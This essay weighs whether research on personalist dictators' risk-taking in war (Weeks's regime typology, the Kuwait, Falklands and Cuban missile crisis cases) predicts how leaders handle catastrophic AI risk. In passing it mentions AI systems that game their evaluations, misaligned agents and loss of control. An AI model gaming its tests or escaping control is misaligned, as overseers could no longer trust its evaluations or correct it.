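# Deliberate war and shared accident: which findings about risk-taking leaders carry over to AI

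## What war research studies and how an AI catastrophe would differ

Political scientists who study war initiation ask why some governments start armed conflicts more often than others. Because wars are rare, they mostly count militarized interstate disputes, which are more common. Much of this work relies on the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, a data set of the cases between 1816 and 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force "short of war" against another. Initiating a dispute means being the first to threaten or use force. Most disputes never become wars, so a leader who initiated many disputes may have made many threats but done little fighting.

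Research on war usually compared democracies with all other regimes. Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) also divided autocracies by the leader's domestic audience, meaning the people inside the country who could punish the leader for a foreign policy that went wrong. In a democracy this audience is mainly the voters, in a one-party state it may be a politburo, and in a military junta it may be the other officers. A personalist regime is an autocracy in which one person controls the army, the party and appointments, so no organised group can punish him. A constrained regime is either a democracy or an autocracy whose elite can remove the leader. Weeks found large differences among autocracies, and those run by a strong civilian elite were no more belligerent overall than democracies.

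Governments and companies are building AI systems that some researchers think could cause a catastrophe. Readers of research on war might expect leaders who take risks with armies to take risks with this technology too. That prediction would be a transfer, meaning that it uses a causal finding from one setting to predict behaviour in another. Whether it works depends on why leaders without a domestic audience start more disputes, and on how much an AI catastrophe would resemble a war. The behaviour to explain in both settings is risk acceptance, which means going ahead although failure is possible. A leader may accept a risk because he likes taking risks, because he has little to lose personally, because the potential gain is large, or because he thinks the danger is small.

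### How AI could cause a catastrophe nobody intended

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that most analysts sorted AI's dangers into misuse and accident. Misuse covers people who use AI to do harm, for instance with faked video or automated phishing. Accident covers systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's incentives, or when existing incentives push people to build or use it dangerously. This can lead to harm even if nobody intends it and no system malfunctions. Their example is the European railway system of 1914, whose interlocking timetables, on one prominent reading, forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. Historians still argue about how much the railways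 mattered.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment and mistakes fall roughly within the older category of accident. Much of the worry about a catastrophic accident is about misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its makers wanted.

An AI catastrophe can happen by accident because of how developers build AI systems. Programmers write the instructions for an ordinary program, but developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well. Nobody can reliably predict from those numbers what the system will do in situations the tests didn't cover, so a system may pass its tests and still have learned the wrong aim. If it is also an agent, able to act on its own through computers or machines, it may do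 a lot of damage before anyone steps in. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned agents with general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, is the broadest recent review of the evidence. On accidents, Inside Privacy's summary for lawyers, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, reports that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely and that agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. The extreme case is loss of control, in which at least one system operates beyond anyone's control. ASIS, an association of security professionals, rightly describes this as a hypothesised risk in its account of the report.

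Racing means developing AI faster, or with less safety work, than one would without a rival. It is a structural cause of accidents, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate with a small case from early 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Competition and concern for their jobs led them to give up some safety, though nobody wanted a death.

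Competitive pressure is harder to relieve between states than between firms. Inside a country, a legislature or regulator can impose one safety rule on every firm, so that no firm loses ground by obeying it, but no authority can do the same for governments. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". Work knew about the accident risk but expected competition to override it.

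This view makes it harder to apply the war finding to AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may help more to ask why the slope became so steep than to ask what set it off. Weeks instead explains what a state does by who leads it and who can remove him. If racing causes most of the danger from AI, regime type may matter much less than it does for disputes.

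### Three differences between the gambles

The most obvious difference is intent. A leader who starts a dispute means to threaten or hurt the other side, while one who orders a more capable AI system wants it to work, and a catastrophe would defeat his purpose. Misuse is a large exception. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that even AI that does what its users want creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. A ruler who turns AI on his enemies is making much the same decision as one who sends an army, so the war finding should apply to him with little adjustment. It is harder to apply to a catastrophe that nobody intended.

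A leader who attacks hopes that the enemy will bear most of the harm, but he can't choose who is harmed by an AI accident. Shared accident risk is the chance of unintended harm that falls on the actor who caused it, on its rivals and on bystanders. It gives a leader a reason to be careful, because he stands to lose something himself even if he is safe from punishment. But much of the harm would fall on foreigners, whose losses he may ignore. Economists would call that part of the danger an externality. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are fairly hopeful about this problem. They think that once leaders see a risk as collective, even competitors have something to gain from managing it together, and they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

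The danger from AI is also harder to judge in advance than the danger of war, because there is much less to count. General staffs often misjudge wars, but they can count the other side's divisions, and everyone in the room knows that wars kill people and that countries lose them. The 2026 safety report describes AI's trajectory as "deeply uncertain", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). Testing doesn't fully resolve this uncertainty, since some systems game their evaluations. A think-tank briefing on the same findings, BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists this among the factors that make pre-release assessments less reliable. A leader acts on perceived risk, the probability he assigns to harm, and for AI this could be far from the true probability.

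Poor visibility also makes it harder to punish a leader after a disaster, because an audience must first trace the harm to his decision. People generally know who ordered an invasion, but an AI accident may involve many engineers, managers and ministers, each with a small part in it, and some of them will have reasons to deny that anything happened.

All three contrasts are less clear in practice. Some wars began through confusion, and a developer who continues after hearing a warning has, in a sense, made a choice.

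### What it takes to carry a finding over

Applying a causal finding somewhere new requires reason to think that the mechanism, the chain of steps from cause to effect, exists there too, along with the conditions it depends on. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives the example of free insecticide-treated bed nets, which reduce malaria where people hang them properly. In another population, people may use the nets for fishing, and then the programme can fail even though the insecticide kills mosquitoes just as well.

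The philosopher Daniel Steel set out a method for such problems in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), under the name comparative process tracing. His main case is aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces. Experiments had shown that it causes cancer in several animal species, though the effect varied a lot from one species to the next. People with aflatoxin in their diet also had more liver cancer, but many of the same people carried hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer by itself. The method runs as follows:

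1. Learn the mechanism where the evidence is good. For aflatoxin this meant tracing, in animals, the metabolic stages that lie between eating the poison and developing a tumour.
2. Work out at which stages the two settings are most likely to differ.
3. Find a bottleneck, a late stage through which any influence of the cause on the outcome has to pass.
4. Compare the two settings there. If aflatoxin changes the bottleneck stage in humans as it does in animals, then any differences further up the chain have not blocked the effect.

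Researchers could do part of this work on human cells in a laboratory. This shortcut matters because anyone who had to establish the whole mechanism in humans would already know whether aflatoxin harms them and would no longer need the rat studies. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi cites the philosopher Julian Reiss, who doubts that the aflatoxin researchers avoided it.

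A reckless temperament or the absence of an audience affects how often disputes occur only by influencing a leader's decision to go ahead. It's less clear that an AI accident has to depend on such a decision. At Uber, for example, engineers switched off automatic emergency braking in the company's self-driving test cars.

Russo (2009), reviewing the book in *Comparative process tracing*, also sets out conditions for Steel's inference. At least some members of the new population must have the mechanism in working order, with nothing blocking it, and the mechanisms in the original setting must not push in opposite directions. The second condition is hard to meet for rulers. A dictator whom nobody can punish has less to fear from failure, but he may also regard the country as his own property and be anxious not to lose it. If both mechanisms operate, finding one of them in the new setting doesn't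 establish the direction of the total effect. Russo's own objection is that different mechanisms can produce the same statistics. A record in which personalist leaders start more disputes would fit equally well with a lack of punishment or with such regimes bringing aggressive men to the top.

A little algebra makes the role of conditions exact. Khosrowi writes the outcome for an individual as

Y = c + b·X + g·W·X + v

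where X is the cause, Y the outcome, W a condition that strengthens or weakens the cause, c a baseline and v everything else. Raising X by one unit changes Y by b + g·W. A result from one place will therefore mislead in another if W has a different value there, or if g does. Khosrowi's illustrations come from schools. Smaller classes may help more where teachers are better, which is a difference in W. Supplementary teaching may strengthen the effect of schooling in one place and weaken it in another, where classmates look down on the pupils who need it, and there g has changed its sign.

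Let X be personalist rule, Y risk acceptance, and W the chance that an audience could trace a disaster to the leader who caused it. Suppose g·W accounts for most of X's effect on Y in war, because constrained leaders avoid risks for fear of blame and personalist leaders don't need to. If W is close to zero for AI accidents, most of the difference in risk acceptance between the two kinds of leader disappears.

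Before generalising a result, methodologists usually check the people, the cause, the outcome and the context. Going from war to AI changes at least the outcome and the context. It also changes the people where company executives make decisions that heads of government would make in a war. With these differences, we should not expect the size of an effect to carry over. Expecting its direction to carry over is more realistic, because that requires weaker assumptions.

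Some of the evidence may also be out of date, because the dispute data begin in 1816. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that findings about society go out of date, and may do so quickly when their subject changes quickly.

Khosrowi's most serious warning is about predicting events that have not happened yet. Aflatoxin researchers were explaining cancers that already existed, but no one has data on how leaders behave before and after an AI catastrophe, so statistics from the new setting can't show whether the mechanism operates there. Khosrowi recommends qualitative evidence for such cases, such as expert judgement and people's reports of how they would act, while admitting that people misjudge themselves and sometimes have reasons to mislead. For AI, the nearest substitutes are accidents with other technologies and the recorded conduct of governments and laboratories.

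### Two questions to ask of each mechanism

A mechanism that produces risk-taking in war might carry over to AI only in part, so it needs two tests: whether it still leads leaders to accept risk, and whether it still makes personalist leaders accept more risk than constrained ones.

Some invented numbers show that whether leaders take more risks with AI than in war is a separate question from whether regime type still predicts who takes them. Suppose personalist leaders go ahead with 30 out of 100 dangerous military ventures and constrained leaders with 10. For dangerous AI projects the figures might be 40 and 40, because neither kind of leader believes the warnings. Risk-taking would then be higher than in war, and regime type would not predict it. In Khosrowi's notation, c has gone up and b + g·W has fallen to zero. The figures might instead be 12 and 4, if everyone is more careful with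 a danger that could kill them too. Both kinds of leader would then take fewer risks than in war, but personalist leaders would still go ahead three times as often as constrained ones.

If personalist leaders still take more risks than other leaders with AI, it matters a great deal which governments hold the most dangerous systems. If they don't, but leaders in general still take those risks, a democracy has as much reason to restrain its own developers as to worry about a dictator's.

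## Separating the mechanisms inside the war finding

Much of the evidence that personalist leaders start more disputes comes from Weeks, who set it out in *Strongmen and Straw Men* and then at greater length in her 2014 book, *Dictators at War and Peace*. She classifies autocracies by whether a domestic audience can remove the leader and whether the people in power are civilians or soldiers. This gives four types, which build on earlier work by the political scientist Dan Slater. In a machine, a civilian elite can remove the leader, and in a junta, a group of officers can. A boss is a civilian dictator whom nobody can remove, and a strongman is equally secure but came up through the army. Bosses and strongmen are the personalist leaders, and machines and juntas are the constrained autocracies.

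Weeks expected juntas to be more warlike than machines, because officers gain from arms build-ups and tend to doubt that diplomacy will work. She expected both personalist types to be more warlike than either, and strongmen to be the most warlike.

### What Weeks counted and what she found

Weeks's main test covers 1946 to 1999. Each row of the data, called a directed dyad-year, describes one country's behaviour towards another in one year, so Iraq towards Kuwait in 1990 is one row and Kuwait towards Iraq in 1990 is another. She tests whether the first country's regime type affects whether it initiates a militarized dispute against the second. Her measure of regime type builds on Barbara Geddes's classification of autocracies. She also used fixed effects, which remove the influence of whatever stays constant in a unit such as a pair of countries.

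The table gives her results as reported in a published discussion of the book, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016). A country-year is one country observed for one year.

| Type | Who can remove the leader | Example | Country-years | Starting disputes | Fighting wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian elite | Soviet Union under Khrushchev | 627 | No more often than democracies | As successful as democracies |
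| Junta | Military officers | Argentina in 1982 | 294 | Significantly more often than democracies and machines | Lost 3 of 8, no significant difference |
| Boss | Nobody | Iraq under Saddam Hussein | 548 | Significantly more often than democracies and machines | Lost significantly more often |
| Strongman | Nobody | Egypt under Nasser | 584 | As for bosses, and slightly more often | Lost significantly more often |

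The war results cover a longer period because Weeks added the years between the world wars. According to her book, only 12.5% of personalist leaders defeated in war lost office within two years, whereas leaders with a domestic audience were far more likely to do so.

The result for juntas depends on how Weeks classifies two of Japan's wars. Alex Weisiger, a reviewer in the roundtable, points out that Japan fought four of the juntas' eight wars. Weeks counts one of those four as a defeat and the rest as draws. If she had also counted Japan's war in China and its border war at Nomonhan as defeats, juntas would have done about as badly as personalist leaders. The contrast between personalist leaders and machine regimes doesn't depend on such choices, so it is more secure and a better basis for any transfer to AI.

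Weisiger also notes that the four types leave out many autocracies. They cover 2,053 country-years but omit 1,475 from new or unstable regimes and 1,446 from stable autocracies that Geddes had not classified. Most of the unclassified autocracies are monarchies, including those of the Persian Gulf, where a ruling family can sometimes remove the king. Weisiger thinks many of them could plausibly count as machines. The gap matters for AI because some Gulf monarchies are investing heavily in the technology.

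Weisiger also worries that over 60% of the machine country-years come from communist states. Their leaders may have avoided risky wars because they believed history was on their side, in which case Weeks would be attributing an effect of ideology to the audience. But when Weisiger made a preliminary check, the result seemed to come mainly from the non-communist machines, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party.

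Another reviewer, Hein Goemans, objects to the unit of analysis. Regime type usually stays the same from year to year, so adding a row for every year inflates the number of observations and makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Weeks replies that the strongest known predictors of conflict, such as distance, trade and shared interests, describe pairs of countries, and that a simpler data set would have left them out. This is a good reason to use pairs, but it doesn't address the repeated years.

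What the finding implies for a particular country depends heavily on how that country is classified. Weeks generally treats China after 1976 as a machine, and Dan Reiter, who introduces the roundtable, infers that China should be unlikely to initiate dangerous disputes over Taiwan. Weeks's data stop at 1999. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018 under Xi Jinping, and anyone who now considers Xi a personalist leader would infer the opposite from the same research.

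### The four factors in a decision to fight

Weeks explains these patterns by four things that leaders and their audiences weigh up before using force:

- what they would gain by winning, compared with carrying on without a war;
- what fighting costs, whoever wins;
- what defeat would cost on top of that;
- how likely they are to win.

A simple formula shows how the factors combine. Let R be the gain from winning, F the cost of fighting, D the cost of defeat and p the chance of winning, with R and D both measured against the status quo. Attacking is worth it to the leader if p·R − (1 − p)·D − F is greater than zero, which is the same as

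p > (D + F) / (R + D)

Suppose that R and D are both 10 and F is 2. The leader needs at least a 12/20, or 60%, chance of winning. If nobody can punish a leader and his D is only 2, he needs 4/12, or about 33%. He will start every war the first leader would start, plus those with a chance of winning between 33% and 60%. He therefore fights more often, and he loses a larger share of his wars because the extra ones are harder to win. A difference in D alone could therefore produce both of Weeks's main results.

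Weeks argues that personalist leaders escape punishment, which lowers D. Weeks also argues that the way leaders gain power in these regimes favors men who like using force, and that no one can reliably restrain or remove the most belligerent once they are in office. A leader who likes using force minds the fighting less, which lowers F, and his temperament may also raise R if he has grand ambitions.

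Neither claim requires a leader to misjudge his chances. Weeks's basic argument assumes that leaders' estimates of their chances of winning are unbiased, meaning right on average even if sometimes wrong. A personalist leader in this model knows that he has a one-in-three chance and attacks anyway. However, in her roundtable reply, Weeks includes inaccurate assessments of the chances of winning among the things that regime type influences. Poor information is therefore best treated as a separate mechanism that could operate with or without the other two.

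### Saddam Hussein in Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, partly over money. *Everything in Hand* recounts that Iraq had borrowed billions from Kuwait to pay for its eight-year war with Iran. Saddam wanted the emir to forgive the debt, but the emir refused. Kuwait then raised its oil output while prices were falling, which left Iraq deeper in debt. Iraqi troops reached Kuwait's capital on the first day, but a coalition led by the United States drove them out early in 1991.

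Weeks sees this as a gamble that a less megalomaniacal leader with more to fear from punishment would have declined. Saddam's career fits both of her claims. In 1959 he took part in an attempt to murder Iraq's prime minister, and in 1979 he began his presidency with a bloody purge of his own party. After he lost in Kuwait, his forces crushed uprisings in the south and north of the country, and he stayed in power until American troops removed him in 2003. Plenty of Iraqis wanted to punish him, but no organised group within the regime was able to.

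Poor information may have contributed too. *Everything in Hand* also relates that Saddam's regime sacked, tortured and shot a health minister, and officials under such a ruler have good reason to keep bad news to themselves. Goemans suggests that facts contradicting a personalist leader's beliefs about his opponent may never reach him. Studies of advisers and misperception examine this possibility directly.

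*The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) suggests a different explanation, connecting the decision to Iraqi fears about the end of the Cold War. By early 1990 Saddam expected the United States to have no equal for about five years, until Japan and Germany restored a balance. He feared that the Americans and Israelis would use those years to destabilise his regime. When Kuwait overproduced oil that summer, the Iraqi leadership took it as proof that the Kuwaiti royal family had joined a plot already under way. On this reading, Saddam attacked because he thought leaving things as they were would be dangerous.

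The political scientist Gregory Gause supports this view with an argument about timing, summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Devil Made Him Do It*. An opportunist would have attacked Iran in 1979, when the shah had fallen and the new government was wrecking its officer corps. Iraq waited until September 1980, after Iran's new leaders had repeatedly encouraged Iraqis to revolt and Iraqi Shiites had shown serious discontent. Kuwait had been weaker than Iraq for many years before Iraq invaded it in 1990. If Saddam had waited another year or two, he would also have had a small nuclear arsenal.

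Regime type does not easily explain the timing of a war. Iraq was already a personalist regime in 1985 and didn't invade Kuwait then. Goemans makes the general point that something constant cannot explain why a regime fought in one year and not in another. Weeks accepts that later research needs to add factors that change over time. The two accounts of Kuwait are compatible, since fear could explain why Saddam invaded in 1990 while his freedom from punishment explains why nobody stopped him. But if fear was the main cause, a constrained leader who was equally frightened might also have invaded.

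### Why the data cannot separate the mechanisms

Goemans's more damaging objection is that the four factors vary together. In Weeks's theory, each type of regime has its own combination of gain, costs and odds, and the four factors all push in the same direction. Strongmen have the most reasons to fight and machines the fewest. Comparing how often each type starts disputes therefore can't show which factor is responsible. Goemans asks which of the four makes machines more peaceful than juntas, and finds no way to tell from the book.

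The formula makes the difficulty concrete. The constrained leader above, with R and D at 10 and F at 2, needs a 60% chance. Any one of the following changes would lead him to attack at a true chance of one in three:

- Nobody can punish him, so defeat costs him 2 instead of 10.
- His advisers flatter him, and he believes the chance is 60% when it is really one in three.
- He enjoys using force, so that fighting is worth 3.3 to him instead of costing him 2.
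- He expects to lose 5.3 if he stays at peace, which makes victory worth more to him by comparison and defeat hurt less.

An observer who saw only the wars and their results would find the same record in every case.

Case studies are one way to separate the mechanisms, because a historian can look at what a leader knew and feared. Goemans thinks Weeks is particularly strong on who consulted whom, but he complains that she never systematically works out how a machine regime or a democracy would have behaved in Saddam's position. Without that comparison, a case study can show that a mechanism was present but not that it changed the outcome.

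In her reply, Weeks defends the fit between her theory and the bargaining model of war but doesn't directly answer the bundling objection. The model is meant to explain why two governments fight when both could usually do better by striking a deal. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both would prefer to war. In her account, this range shrinks when a leader is immune to the costs of war, gains privately from it, or misjudges his chances, and regime type influences all three. This clarifies her theory but also confirms that several mechanisms operate together in the same regimes.

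When applying the war finding to AI, it matters which mechanism is responsible, because one may still operate there while another does not. Someone predicting who will start disputes may not need to know this. If strongmen are dangerous, it matters little for the prediction which of their characteristics is to blame.

### When fear of removal causes war

Weeks treats the threat of punishment mainly as a restraint, but Goemans and his co-authors argue that it can also push leaders into war. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders and War*, a 2010 article by Alexandre Debs and Goemans, starts from how countries replace their leaders. Where this usually takes violence, a leader is harder to replace, and his survival depends more on what happens abroad, because a conflict or a bad settlement can change how much armed force he controls. An elected prime minister who gives up a disputed province may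 lose the next election, but a dictator who does so may look weak to men with guns, which leaves him less room for a peaceful compromise. Debs and Goemans use this to explain both why democracies rarely fight each other and why some autocracies fight more than others.

Their argument changes the meaning of the 12.5% figure. A leader deciding whether to risk defeat should consider both how likely he is to lose office and what would happen to him afterwards. Suppose a constrained leader who loses a war has a 50% chance of losing office, and quiet retirement counts as a harm of 1. His expected punishment is 0.5. A personalist leader has a 12.5% chance of losing office but expects to be killed if he does, which counts as a harm of 10, so his expected punishment is 1.25. With these invented numbers, the personalist leader has more to fear from defeat, even though he is much less likely to lose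 office. Weeks's evidence on survival shows that personalist leaders rarely lose office after losing wars. It does not show that they ignore the possibility, and those who feared it most may have avoided war altogether.

Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans extend the idea in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011). A leader who already expects to be overthrown has little left to lose from a military defeat, but a victory might save him, so war becomes a gamble for resurrection. In the formula, D falls because the alternative to war is already so bad. The threat of removal also changes over time, so this account can explain why the same regime fights in one year and not in another.

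The test case is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Goemans thinks General Galtieri, who led the junta, feared that the navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, would overthrow him if he didn't act. Recent history made that fear reasonable. Of the 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982, about 38% did so irregularly, and three-quarters of those were severely punished, most often by exile. Weeks replies that the deposed leaders of juntas like Argentina's usually faced only light punishment, and that Galtieri was imprisoned for the invasion, and only after democracy had returned. She adds that junta members had favoured the war before they took power.

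Weeks makes the stronger case in this exchange that the invasion was not a desperate gamble. Weisiger, who does not defend her reading of the case, also thinks the junta had decent reasons to expect that Britain would not fight. But Weeks and Goemans agree that Galtieri, Argentina's leader, worried about what Anaya wanted, and Anaya wanted the islands. Galtieri had a domestic audience that could remove him, and it pushed him towards war.

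### Audiences that want the risk

Alexander Downes develops this last point in the roundtable. Weeks assumes that civilians in a machine control their army. Where they don't, a civilian leader may lose office for refusing to fight, or the army may start the fighting itself. In 1931 Japanese troops provoked a war in Manchuria against the prime minister's orders. Under Japan's constitution the armed services could also bring down any cabinet by withdrawing the army or navy minister. Weeks answers that she classes Japan as a junta by 1937, whoever was prime minister, because the people who could remove him were officers. She concedes that she did not consider whether juntas under civilian leaders behave differently from other juntas.

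Egypt in 1967 is a harder case for Weeks. She classes President Nasser as a strongman, and his record fits, since he lost a war with Israel disastrously and stayed in office. Downes, relying on research by Risa Brooks, describes a rivalry between Nasser and his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer. Amer sent Egyptian forces into the Sinai without consulting Nasser, and historians still can't say with confidence who decided to close the Straits of Tiran, which Israel regarded as a cause for war. Nasser survived only by purging his rivals in the army afterwards. Weeks agrees that the case is difficult to classify and leaves it to specialists on Egypt.

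If Downes is right about Egypt, the leader didn't fully choose a war that the statistical analysis attributes to the leader's freedom from punishment. Both of Weeks's claims about personalist leaders assume that the leader makes the decision. Her claim about constrained leaders also assumes that the audience punishes recklessness, but Anaya shows that an audience may punish caution instead. An audience of citizens or colleagues who want their country to win a race may not restrain anyone.

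### Nuclear weapons programmes

*Making It Personal* (2014), by Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks, extends the finding from war to the pursuit of nuclear weapons. Earlier statistical work had found little connection between regime type and proliferation. Way and Weeks separated personalist dictatorships from other autocracies and found that the personalist regimes were substantially more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They argue that personalist leaders find these weapons attractive as protection for their own rule, and that fewer people at home can stop such leaders.

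A nuclear programme resembles an AI project more closely than an invasion does. It takes years of technical work, and a leader can run into trouble without fighting anyone. The finding therefore makes it more plausible that personalist rulers take more risks outside war as well. But it concerns deliberate attempts to acquire a weapon, and it doesn't measure how carefully anyone handled the technology. It also doesn't separate the two reasons Way and Weeks give. Personalist rulers may build bombs because they are frightened, because nobody stops them, or both.

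### Four mechanisms to test

Four mechanisms in the research could each make personalist leaders more willing to take risks. Weeks argues for two of them, escape from punishment and temperament. Studies of leaders' life histories examine temperament separately from regime type. The third, poor information, appears in her reply and in Goemans's review. The fourth, fear of the status quo, comes from the accounts of Kuwait and from Goemans's work with Debs and Chiozza. Each mechanism works only under certain conditions, which the table lists so that readers can check whether they also hold for AI.

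| Mechanism | Effect on the leader's reckoning | What it presupposes | Why personalist leaders would differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from punishment | Failure costs him less | Other leaders do expect punishment, because an audience can see the failure, trace it to the leader and want to punish it | No organised group can remove them |
| Poor information | He believes that success is likelier than it is | Someone in the country knows the true odds, and fear or flattery keeps the news from the leader | Officials risk more by contradicting them |
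| Temperament | Using force costs him less or attracts him more | The leader decides for himself, and the venture appeals to a taste for force | A violent road to power selects such men, and nobody removes them later |
| Fear of the status quo | Holding back looks worse than taking the risk | The leader sees a threat at home or abroad and expects success to remove it | Losing office more often means exile, prison or death, although constrained leaders can be frightened too |

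## How far war is deliberate and an AI accident is not

War and AI accidents differ less in how deliberate they are than it seems. Leaders sometimes risk a war they don't want, and a government or company can decide to risk an accident. This matters because all four mechanisms describe a leader who decides to go ahead with something dangerous, and they would explain little about accidents that nobody chose to risk.

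### Three questions about a risky decision

The words "deliberate" and "accidental" mix together three questions:

1. Is the harm intended?
2. Does the person who decides know about the risk?
3. Who bears the harm?

Whether someone intends harm, whether they know the risk, and who bears the harm are separate questions. Saddam Hussein meant to harm Kuwait, knew that wars can go badly, and expected Kuwaitis to suffer most. The Uber engineers who switched off emergency braking didn't want anyone to die, but they knew it was meant to prevent collisions, and the person who died was a pedestrian. An operator may also run a large risk without knowing it, as the staff at Chernobyl did in 1986 because of a flaw in their reactor's design.

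In criminal law, someone who foresees a serious, unjustified risk and takes it anyway is reckless. Recklessness is less blameworthy than intending the harm but more blameworthy than failing to notice the danger. Much of what leaders do in a crisis is closer to recklessness than to intention.

### Brinkmanship

A government practises brinkmanship when it deliberately raises the risk of a disaster it doesn't want, hoping that its opponent will back down first. Thomas Schelling (1980), an economist who studied nuclear strategy, gave the idea its usual name in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* titled "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance".

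Schelling was trying to solve the problem that a nuclear-armed state can't convincingly threaten to start a war that would destroy it too. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts his illustration of two climbers roped together, arguing beside a crevasse. Neither would believe a threat to jump, but one of them can move closer to the edge, where he might slip. Another History News Network article describes two people dancing towards a cliff. To win, one of them only has to show that he will accept a higher chance of falling than the other will.

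An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose a leader would lose 10 by giving way and 1,000 in a nuclear war. Nobody should believe he will start a war to avoid giving way. But a step that carries a 0.5% chance of war has an expected loss of only 5, so his opponent has good reason to think he will take it. The danger builds up if the crisis continues. If the chance of war is 2% each day, the chance over thirteen days is about 23%.

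The leader also has to give up some control. If he could always stop at the last moment, his opponent would have nothing to fear from being brought close to war. The danger has to come from something neither leader fully controls, such as a nervous crew or a misread signal. A war that began this way would be unintended, although both leaders had knowingly accepted the risk.

Most disputes stop short of war, so some of the behaviour behind Weeks's finding about personalist leaders was probably a gamble that the dispute would not escalate. The data don't record what each leader expected, so nobody can say how much. But the finding is at least partly about knowingly accepted risk, which makes it a better starting point for AI than a finding about planned invasions.

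### Cuba in October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Most of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites and then invade, his aide Theodore Sorensen told the Harvard Gazette (2007). Kennedy chose a naval blockade. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, he knew that a public demand would put the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's prestige at stake and might lock both sides into positions they couldn't leave. He went ahead because he saw no other way to get the missiles out before they became operational. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) models the crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time.

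On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered this. The National Security Archive (2008), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, uses work by the journalist Michael Dobbs to explain how it happened. The plane had flown over positions near the American naval base at Guantanamo, where Soviet troops were moving up nuclear cruise missiles. General Leonid Garbuz, the deputy commander of Soviet forces on the island, wanted to keep the photographs from the Pentagon. General Stepan Grechko, who ran the air defences, tried several times to find their commander, Issa Pliyev, but failed, and there was no time to reach Moscow. Both men knew that Pliyev had repeatedly asked for permission to shoot down spy planes and had received no answer. Grechko thought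 for a moment and said, "let's take responsibility ourselves."

The Americans had taken a chance as well. A listening ship had picked up Soviet air-defence radar shortly after midnight, and the radar stayed on all day. The air force called off three other U-2 flights but sent Anderson. The next morning the Soviet defence minister, Malinovsky (1962), told Khrushchev that two missiles had brought the plane down. The generals intended to destroy an aircraft, and Khrushchev learned about it afterwards. Whether the harm was intended depends on whose decision and which harm we mean.

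That night a Soviet submarine, B-59, may have come close to firing a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022) reconstructed the incident from sailors' recollections. When the submarine surfaced to charge its batteries, American planes flew low over it with searchlights and fired their cannon, and destroyers cut across its path. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, apparently thought war had begun. He ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

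The evidence for the most important step is second-hand. The men who say that Savitsky called for the torpedo did not witness the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only public talk about the incident he avoided discussing nuclear weapons and his own part.

Another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union on the same day. A National Security Archive (2022) chronology includes Kennedy's comment that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word". Dobbs told WUSF's *On The Brink* (2008) that by the end the two leaders were practically on the same side, and that the real danger came from chance events. But those events were dangerous only because both leaders had put armed forces close together, and Dobbs adds that the two men had helped create the mess they were trying to escape. The generals and the captain made the crucial decisions of that day, which Kennedy and Khrushchev's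 earlier decisions had made possible.

The Harvard Gazette reports that historians, in hindsight, put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. People often say Kennedy gave the same range after the crisis. Neither estimate shows what he believed when he ordered the blockade.

Both leaders could lose office. Kennedy faced voters, and Khrushchev led the type of regime Weeks calls a "machine", whose civilian elite removed him two years later. The crisis shows that constrained leaders will sometimes knowingly accept a risk of catastrophe that their own people would share, though one case can't overturn a statistical pattern.

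### Inadvertent escalation

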